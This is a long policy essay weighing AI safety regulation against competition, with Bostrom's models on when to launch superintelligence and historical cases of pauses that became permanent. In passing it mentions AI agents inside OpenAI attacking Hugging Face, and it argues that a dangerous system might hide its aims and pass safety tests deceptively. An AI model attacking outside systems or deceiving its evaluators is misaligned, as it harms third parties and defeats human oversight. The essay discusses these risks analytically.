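Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly in September 2026, but safety laws cannot have done much to create that duopoly, which is awkward for his theory. At that time, the United States had no federal licensing system for AI, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, and SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months.

In his August post, Amodei gave a simpler explanation, which is that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He thinks open models only partly solve this, since somebody still needs computers to run them. The $140 million in the earlier calculation covers a single training run and leaves out failed experiments, staff and serving customers. A law that adds $5 million makes entry harder, but repealing it would leave nearly all of the barrier in place.

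Even without a safety law, governments can entrench AI companies by buying from them. The American Conservative warns that as federal agencies and the armed forces come to depend on particular AI suppliers, officials will have more reason to protect those suppliers from failure.

Kahn thinks the public can accept some loss of competition in return for safety. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model. His other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It has strict safety rules and only a few large manufacturers, but he doubts the rules are the main reason there are so few.

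### How earlier protection ended

Companies have kept regulatory protection for decades. Townhall notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, approved no new major airline in 40 years. But Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, over the objections of most large airlines. New airlines soon entered the market, and the board closed a few years later.

AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century with the government's consent. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against it in 1974, and the company gave up its local telephone networks in 1984. The American Conservative's example of a government-backed cartel, the National Recovery Administration's industry codes, ended much sooner. The Supreme Court struck them down in 1935, less than two years after Congress authorised them.

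These reversals were incomplete. Many of the new airlines failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers. No one refunded the passengers who had overpaid for decades. One of the regional telephone companies that were split off from AT&T later bought it and took its name. But legislators, judges and voters kept the power to change the rules, and the losses were mostly money and delayed improvements. Compared with extinction, this kind of entrenchment is reversible.

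Forty years would be a very long time in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His complaint is that governments are slow to act on AI, but they could be just as slow to repeal a bad law.

### Whether self-improving AI would make a lead permanent

Self-improvement could widen a company's lead just as it could a country's. Suppose a competitor stays six months behind the leader. If capabilities double every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the competitor's. If they double every three months, the ratio is 4, and if they double every month, it is 64. A rule that held competitors back by six months would therefore matter little if capabilities doubled every year, but a great deal if they doubled every month.

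Sacks wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI claim their lead is already widening because of self-improvement, though he cannot check this from outside their laboratories. Competitors would find it harder to keep up by copying if the leaders stopped releasing their best systems and used them only for research.

In the extreme case, a company could become too powerful for any court to break up. AT&T never had the means to defy the government, but a company with obedient superintelligence might, so the historical examples would offer little reassurance. Such power would be a form of political lock-in, and an unregulated race could produce it as easily as a captured regulator could. Sacks calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", but the market may not stay decentralised if governments leave it alone.

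Some safety rules would make this outcome less likely. Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one would directly slow the process that widens the lead. Competitors would have time to catch up if the wait applied only to the leading company, but if it applied equally to everyone, the leader would still pull away, only more slowly. A licence that only the richest companies could afford would have the opposite effect, because it would remove competitors just when a lead was becoming harder to reverse.

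A full pause could also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, they could keep selling the models they had already released, and no new American frontier models would compete with them during the pause.

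## Benefits lost through delay

A pause that kept new frontier models off the market would delay any good those models could do. Critics count this delay as permanent harm because the lost time can't be recovered. They are partly right, since some benefits would come too late for the people who needed them, though others would be worth just as much when they arrived.

### Late benefits and lost benefits

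Suppose AI would raise a country's income by a quarter from 2030 onwards, and a two-year pause delays the rise to 2032. People permanently lose two years of extra income, worth half of what they now earn in a year. From 2032, their income is the same as it would have been without the pause. If AI raises the rate of growth instead, the country stays two years behind for good, but it still reaches the same income levels. Much the same is true of knowledge, since a theorem proved in 2032 is as useful from then on as if it had been proved in 2030.

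Losses from delay can usually be made up later, but a cure that arrives late cannot help people who have already died. The loss may also be permanent for people who lose their sight or memory before a treatment exists.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths, which is probably true of any long delay. He also compared those deaths to murder. That is a stretch, because murder requires an intent to kill, and a legislator who votes for a pause is trying to prevent deaths. Andreessen's standard would also condemn a company whose haste led its AI to kill people, so policies should be compared by how many deaths each leads to.

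About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year. Suppose, as generously as possible to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths. A one-year delay then costs 62 million lives. Since about eight billion people are alive, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

62 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, expects a cut of one point and should accept the delay even if AI would prevent all deaths. Someone who starts from a risk of 1 per cent expects a cut of 0.1 points, and should accept the delay only if AI would prevent a fairly small share of deaths.

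### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence gives the most careful version of the argument from lost lives. It takes a person-affecting view, which judges a policy only by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Bostrom compares developing AI to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents of AI often use, because a person can refuse to play roulette and stay healthy.

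His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

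(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 97 per cent, people would have a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, or 42 years on average.

The result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three. Unequal access would also lower this limit. If only one person in a hundred received the treatment and everybody else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the limit would be about 25 per cent.

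Bostrom does not call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, and when a reader took the paper that way, he replied that this description risked being "highly misleading". The inequality gives only the conditions under which average life expectancy rises. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and it treats each extra century as worth as much as the first, although few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the years they had left. It also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

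The same reader asked whether it would be right to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. This plan would give the same average life expectancy as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, but it would leave some people alive to have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the outcome would be extremely unequal. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his simplest model leaves out.

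### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model adds time. Safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, but people keep dying while they wait for it. If the launch happens after t years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

more years. The first part is life before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the long life that follows. The sum is largest at

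t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

The symbols mean the following:

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. If the chance falls by 10 per cent a year, r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.
- m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
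- ln is the natural logarithm.

With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the fraction in square brackets is 1.07 and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the wait is about 9.4 years. If the initial risk is below about 18.6 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, and the best choice is to launch at once.

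That 18.6 per cent is also the risk at launch after waiting. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, people wait until it falls to that level and then launch, with nearly one chance in five of killing everybody. Another year of safety work would then cut the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Over the same year, 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes, and a launch would have saved about four-fifths of them, which is also about two per cent of people. Waiting any longer would lose more years of life than it saved.

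The best wait before launch is short when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon disappears, but it can also be short when research is very slow. If safety work cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, people facing a 50 per cent chance of extinction would do best to launch at once, since too many would die before the odds improved much.

Bostrom's model uses a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, which favours an earlier launch than the facts about mortality justify. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the current figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die several decades from now. The current rate is the better guide for a decision about the next few years. Using 0.0078 instead of 0.025 in the formula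 lowers the threshold for an immediate launch from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years, or slightly less after allowing for the ageing of today's population.

The interests of old and young people also conflict, which an average does not show. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying within the year should favour launching at any risk below about 36 per cent, while a 40-year-old with a 0.2 per cent chance should want to wait until the risk is near 1 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a real argument against long delays, but acting on it would expose the young to a much greater danger than they would choose for themselves.

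### Discounting and risk aversion

Few people care as much about a year of life in the 28th century as about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3 per cent, so each year of life counts 3 per cent less than the one before it. The centuries after a successful launch then lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight, so it is better to wait longer. In the formula, (m0 + r) becomes (m0 + r + 0.03).

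A launch might make life better as well as longer. If life after it were twice as good, impatience would become a reason to launch earlier, because people would want the better life sooner. A further version adds risk aversion by supposing that a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as valuable. The table gives the best waiting times when safety work cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year.

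| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting should be compared with the basic version, and risk aversion with the row above it. Each lengthens the best wait by about one to two years here. The results are much less stable when safety research is slow. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is zero in the basic version, 29 years with discounting, and zero again if life after the launch is twice as good. A government could hardly base a policy on a result that changes by 29 years depending on how much better it expects life to become.

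In a more elaborate model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety work vary. He expects a burst of progress once a system is finished, because researchers can then test it directly, perhaps with its help. In one scenario, the technology is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for nearly four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, before progress slows further. The best pause after the system is ready lasts about nine months if the initial risk is 20 per cent, and about 16 months if it is 50 per cent. In both cases, it would also be best to shorten the five years of development, if possible, so that the period of faster safety progress starts sooner.

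Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It supports a short delay late in development, much like the waits that Amodei proposes, and counts against a long halt now. But Bostrom assumes the burst of progress and has no data to support it. He also assumes that a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, and a much more capable system might do harm before its official launch.

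### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström, who has credited Bostrom with greatly influencing his thinking, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people now alive, and mainly their well-being rather than what they want. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would rudely dismiss the question rather than accept even 1 per cent.

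Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies would be deciding for eight billion people. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that someone can analyse the trade-offs of an operation without claiming the right to decide for the patient. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. The demand is also awkward for those who favour a pause, since nobody has asked dying people whether they consent to one.

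Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom does discuss concern for family, but expects it to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry for hers. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive and leaves out any wish that humanity should continue after them.

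A reader of the paper reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would expect to live for 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. So a modest concern for future generations is enough to undo much of the case for launching quickly.

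Other readers noted that the model omits outcomes worse than death. If a small group controlled superintelligence and kept everyone else in servitude, the launch would still count as a success in the model as long as people lived long lives. Including such outcomes would increase the estimated risk of an early launch and justify a longer wait if the extra time made them less likely.

### Other routes to longer life

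The argument from lost lives depends on superintelligence being the only way to save them. If medicine could slow ageing without it, far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that they could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does at today's rates.

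Bostrom runs several versions of the model in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, and the best pauses get longer. As one reader objected, he never estimates how likely this is, although he admits it could push the best date back considerably. He replied that research on ageing has so far been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The second point matters because most of the policies in dispute would not restrict such AI. Even MIRI's draft treaty would allow research on medical diagnosis, and the Sanders and Casar bill would let companies keep selling the models they have already released. Caution would therefore deprive patients only of treatments that need a more powerful general model, and nobody knows how many there would be.

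New medicines also have to be approved before they reach patients. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that this typically takes seven to eight years in the United States or Europe. Regulators require many stages of testing because they assume, from experience, that most drug candidates do not work or are not safe. He wrote that AI could produce so many more candidates that they would "jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests and early trials. He adds that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials anyway.

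A year's delay in AI can still matter even if drug approval always takes eight years, because a drug invented a year late reaches patients a year late. Adding eight years of ordinary mortality after the launch to Bostrom's basic model lowers the threshold for an immediate launch only from 18.6 to 18.5 per cent.

If regulators have a backlog of drugs to assess, a one-year interruption in the supply of new candidates may not delay any approvals. Suppose regulators can assess 100 drugs a year and AI proposes 300. The backlog grows by 200 a year, so after one year regulators have enough candidates to continue through the interruption, although some of the later candidates might have been better than those in the queue. If Amodei is right that such a backlog will form, slowing AI for a year would harm patients less than Andreessen supposes.

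Reforming drug approval would help in either case. Getting safe drugs to patients a year sooner would save about as many lives as inventing those drugs a year sooner, and would not increase the risk of human extinction. Amodei wants both strict rules for AI and faster approval for the medicines it helps to create. People who oppose a slowdown because of preventable deaths have good reason to support faster approval, even if they reject strict AI rules.

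### If future generations count

Under the impersonal view, a policy's value depends on all the good and bad it leads to, including the lives of people who will exist only if that policy is chosen. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied this view to delay. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies contains ten trillion stars, and that ten billion people might live around each. By these figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

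Despite the benefits lost through delay, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay uses up only a small fraction of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

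The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar result in *The Precipice* (2020) by considering how the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. He estimated that each year of delay loses roughly one five-billionth of the galaxies humanity could ever reach. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would make up for about 50 million years of delay.

These sums take the impersonal view to an extreme that many people reject, because the 62 million people who die each year hardly register in them. Nobody has to imagine other galaxies to see the difference between the two views, however. It appears in the timing formula as soon as the aim is for humanity to survive, whoever its members are. The yearly chance that a person dies, m0, then gives way to h, the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation. If a successful launch would remove that danger,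 the best moment to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

h / (h + r)

The table compares the results when safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. The two values of h are only illustrations.

| What counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lifespans of people now alive | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
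| Humanity's survival, in a dangerous world | 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
| Humanity's survival, in a safer world | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

Even the impersonal view limits how long people should wait, since a war or an engineered plague could end civilisation in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of deploying AI against the danger of waiting, and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a larger risk, which he thought worrying.

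The two views differ on why extinction would be bad. If it is bad only because eight billion people would die early, it is a much larger version of the early deaths that already happen every year, and a society can reasonably trade one against the other. One critic of Bostrom's paper tested this idea by imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nobody would die early, yet the critic was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Another reader cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most people, without prompting, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

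Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible mixture, and does not claim that it is correct. He says that other considerations would have to settle which date was best overall. He had reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when he wrote that someone who held this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive would die of old age, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed.

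The economist Charles Jones offers a different way to set growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. They can switch it off whenever they like, after which both the growth and the danger stop. They should do so when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10

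Jones starts this ratio at six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

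| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

A society with γ at 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, it would stop after less than five years. Bostrom notes in a summary of the paper that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lengthens life. An extra year of life keeps much more of its value than an extra car or holiday.

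Jones counts future generations, yet his figures are far less cautious than those in *Astronomical Waste*. This is because turning AI off in his model ends growth permanently, so later generations avoid AI's danger but also lose its benefits. A pause that did end would sacrifice much less.

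## Whether temporary restrictions become permanent

The loss from a delay depends on how long it lasts. A permanent pause would deprive humanity of all the benefits advanced AI could have brought, and some philosophers would call that an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" lists permanent stagnation, along with extinction, among four classes of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. This can follow a collapse, or progress can level off far below what people could have achieved. A permanent ban on advanced AI might cause progress to level off in this way. Bostrom's first list of existential risks, published in 2002, included a similar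 possibility, in which a misguided world government stops technological progress.

Some people would not call the plateau a catastrophe, because billions of people could live good lives on it for as long as the Earth stayed habitable, and they might still reach maturity through slower research. But someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in what a mature civilisation could do will estimate that M, the loss from an endless ban, is close to L, the loss from extinction.

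"Never" is a demanding condition, because the people living under a ban could still lift it. Suppose their chance of lifting it is the same every year, and that each year also brings a 0.1 per cent chance that some other disaster, such as an engineered plague, ends civilisation.

| Yearly chance of lifting the ban | Average length of the ban | Chance it still stands after 100 years | Chance that the disaster comes first |
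|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | almost zero | 1% |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 17% |

Even the society in the table that is least likely to lift its ban does so after 200 years on average. Stagnation becomes permanent only if the yearly chance of lifting the ban falls towards zero, or if a disaster happens before the ban is lifted. The disaster counts against the ban only if AI would have prevented it.

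On the impersonal view, a 50-year ban is a much smaller loss than an endless one, but on the person-affecting view the two are nearly the same for most adults now alive, who would die before the 50 years were up. A critic who warns of a "permanent" pause may therefore mean either, and there is much better evidence that a ban could last several decades than that one could last forever.

### How a pause might fail to end

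In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Such restrictions could still be lifted eventually, so permanent stagnation must be less likely than his figure.

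Barnett described several ways an indefinite pause on AI could come about. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law from the start, or extend a pause they had meant to be short. They could also leave AI legal but set requirements so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. He compared this to nuclear power in the United States, where building a reactor is legal but capacity has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators can keep adding restrictions.

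Barnett's best argument concerns the standard of proof for ending a pause. Many people who fear AI expect a dangerous system to hide its aims, even from careful examiners. If a law lets development resume only once a company proves its system is safe, good test results will never be enough, because a deceptive system would produce them too. Barnett doubted that anyone could meet such a standard within decades. People with other motives, such as workers afraid for their jobs, would also campaign to keep the pause. He also thought fear of a sudden jump in capabilities would make governments reluctant to end it.

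In his 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests another way a temporary restriction could become permanent. A government might sincerely plan to allow superintelligence in ten years and then, when the date arrived, think "not today" and choose another date. People often treat an unpleasant thing that is about to happen quite differently from the same thing a year away. Bostrom uses the example of a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. An ordinary discount rate could explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute.

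A temporary restriction could also become permanent even if each person's preferences were consistent. Suppose the people who influence the decision are always healthy and in early middle age, so they have little to lose by waiting a few decades. By the time they are old enough to want AI urgently, younger people have replaced them and also prefer to wait.

Bostrom's timing formula suggests that this succession of decision-makers would cause a long delay, though not an endless one. Under the formula, a 40-year-old should want to wait until the risk from a launch is about 1.2 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent today and safety work cuts it by 10 per cent a year, it reaches that level in about 27 years. People who are 40 then should favour launching. The delay could continue indefinitely if safety work kept falling short of each generation's expectations.

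Bostrom also thinks it matters how a pause begins. Officials who impose one for technical reasons can lift it when those reasons no longer apply. If it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence, a politician who proposes to end it may look reckless regardless of the evidence.

### A leader's pause, a national moratorium and a worldwide ban

Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He therefore compares three kinds of pause partly by how much competition each leaves in place.

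A company with a technological lead could use some of that lead to pause and take extra precautions. The pause would end when a competitor caught up, unless the danger was so clear that the competitor agreed to stop too. Bostrom finds this kind of pause the most attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to make anyone abandon superintelligence for good. It would also be short, because current leads are only a few months.

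A national moratorium can last longer than a single developer's pause because it also covers domestic competitors and continues until the government ends it. However, other countries would continue developing AI, and their progress would give voters and generals a reason to demand an end to the moratorium. Bostrom considers a law that permits advanced AI once it meets certain safety standards. In theory this would be better than a ban, but he expects sensible standards to be hard to write precisely.

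Under a strict worldwide ban, nobody would see foreign hospitals or armies using better AI, and no researcher could move abroad to continue working. Bostrom thinks the risk of giving up advanced AI permanently is greatest under such a ban.

A ban like that is also the hardest to create. Barnett pointed out that most governments lose revenue to tax havens but have failed to eliminate them, because a country that sets low taxes attracts so much money. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require something like a global police state. If he is right, a permanent pause is about as unlikely as a permanent world government, and most attempts at a long pause would break down.

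### Do emergency powers recede?

A more general theory also predicts that restrictions outlast their causes. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, a think tank, the government lost much of its added power after each crisis but never returned to its earlier level. Higgs called this the ratchet effect.

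His own definition is slightly different. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), he said that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to the level "it would have reached if the crisis had not occurred." Nobody can observe that level, which makes the theory hard to test. In *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, Hall and Yonk (2025) describe rival theories, in which government grows because of what citizens demand, what officials want, or new technology. They also report that the federal government had 1.9 million employees in 1950 and 3 million in 2024. The American population more than doubled in that time, so there are now fewer federal employees per person.

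The ratchet effect concerns the overall size and reach of government, and a government can keep growing while it drops particular restrictions. American petrol rationing, for instance, ended in August 1945, as soon as Japan surrendered. A crisis can also leave behind programmes that speed up technological development. One study that Hall and Yonk introduce examines Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly, and finds that the government kept funding vaccine production after the emergency.

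Another study in their collection describes a ratchet between two countries. When the United States expands its government to counter China, China treats this as a crisis and expands its own, and neither has much chance to cut back. Applied to AI, the theory gives some reason to expect that a new safety agency would survive, and at least as much reason to expect lasting military AI programmes, which would make a permanent pause less likely.

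### What became of earlier restrictions

Past restrictions on technology have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to more than half a century.

| Restriction | Reason | Began | What ended it, or where it stands | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | Sonic booms | 1973 | Regulators proposed repeal in 2026, still pending that August | 53 years so far |
| German nuclear moratorium | Fukushima accident | March 2011 | Parliament replaced it with a full phase-out, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 | Under 4 months, then permanent so far |
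| Belgian nuclear phase-out | Safety and waste | 2003 | Parliament repealed it in May 2025 | 22 years |
| EU halt to approving modified crops | Health and environmental fears | 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004, but strict limits on growing the crops remain | 6 years for the halt |
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | Fear of spreading dangerous microbes | July 1974 | Scientists agreed on safeguards in February 1975 | 7 months |
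| US funding pause on some gain-of-function research | Laboratory accidents, fear of a pandemic | October 2014 | Officials adopted a new review process in December 2017 | 3 years |
| Italian order against ChatGPT | Privacy and lack of age checks | March 2023 | OpenAI made changes that satisfied the regulator in April 2023 | 4 weeks |

The supersonic ban illustrates how a rule can outlast its original reasons. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no reliable way to control sonic booms, and researchers could not say how loud a boom people would accept, so the agency banned supersonic flight. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency expected aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed for test flights to demonstrate this. The general ban stayed nonetheless. In 1990 the agency proposed noise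 limits for future supersonic aircraft around airports, but it withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research.

President Trump's order of June 6, 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land but did not itself repeal it. The FAA's subsequent proposal would let an aircraft fly at any speed if the pressure from its boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. The public had until August 17, 2026 to comment, and later that month the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the rule as pending. The order requires final noise standards by June 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

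Replacing the 1973 US supersonic ban, a rule about speed, with a rule about noise has taken half a century. AI laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power could be similarly slow to replace, because computing power, like speed, is only a proxy for the harm that legislators want to prevent. But few people had much reason to fight the supersonic ban. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and airlines bought very few of the Anglo-French Concordes.

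Germany is the critics' best example. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on her plan to keep the country's reactors running longer, and the oldest ones closed. That summer, parliament voted to close all the reactors. However, Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The moratorium gave a large and well-organised anti-nuclear movement the chance to restore the phase-out it had wanted all along.

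This fits Bostrom's point about stigma. A parallel in the American debate is the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some of the pause's main supporters therefore already want part of it to be permanent.

Genetically modified crops come closer to Barnett's case, in which a technology stays legal but hardly anyone can use it. The EU has approved dozens for import, but since 2015 it has let member states ban their cultivation, and more than half did so. EU farmers grow only one commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, but not for older kinds of modified crop.

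The restrictions that ended sooner were narrower, and someone was responsible for writing the rules that would replace them. In the recombinant DNA case, the biologists who called for the pause wanted to resume their experiments. The gain-of-function pause covered federal funding for work that might make certain viruses more dangerous, and did not affect most virus research. Such restrictions can also return. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

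### What these cases can and cannot tell us about AI

These seven cases are not a random sample. Several come from Barnett's essay, where he used them to illustrate quick and lasting moratoriums, and the others are well known. People remember bans that last for decades better than those that end within weeks, so any list made from memory probably exaggerates how often restrictions last. The supersonic ban and the Belgian phase-out also didn't begin as temporary measures, since neither ever had an expiry date. Germany's is the only case in which a short pause with a deadline clearly became permanent policy. To estimate how often that happens, researchers would need to list every temporary restriction from some period and track what happened to each.

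Only the recombinant DNA pause was worldwide, and scientists observed it voluntarily for a few months. The other six restrictions applied in a single country or in the EU. China built reactors while Germany closed them, and American and Brazilian farmers grew the crops that Europeans rejected. This weakens the comparison with permanent stagnation, which requires every country to forgo the technology. Foreign competition may also have helped end some of the bans. Trump's order on supersonic flight, for example, was called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". Countries under a worldwide ban would not face such competition.

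Nuclear testing shows that a treaty can last much longer than a voluntary pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in 1958. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the Americans followed within weeks, although Barnett counts it among the pauses that later became indefinite. Two years later, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left underground tests legal, which made it easier to accept, and it is still in force after 63 years.

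An informal pause between AI companies is weak evidence of how long an AI treaty would last. If the United States and China ever signed a verified ban, the test ban treaty suggests it could last for generations.

### AI restrictions so far

Governments have mostly loosened their AI rules early. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Neither the order nor the Act paused AI development, but their early loosening is some evidence against the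 claim that AI rules are hard to remove.

Companies have also started their own pauses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its safeguards and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitoring continued after the two weeks ended.

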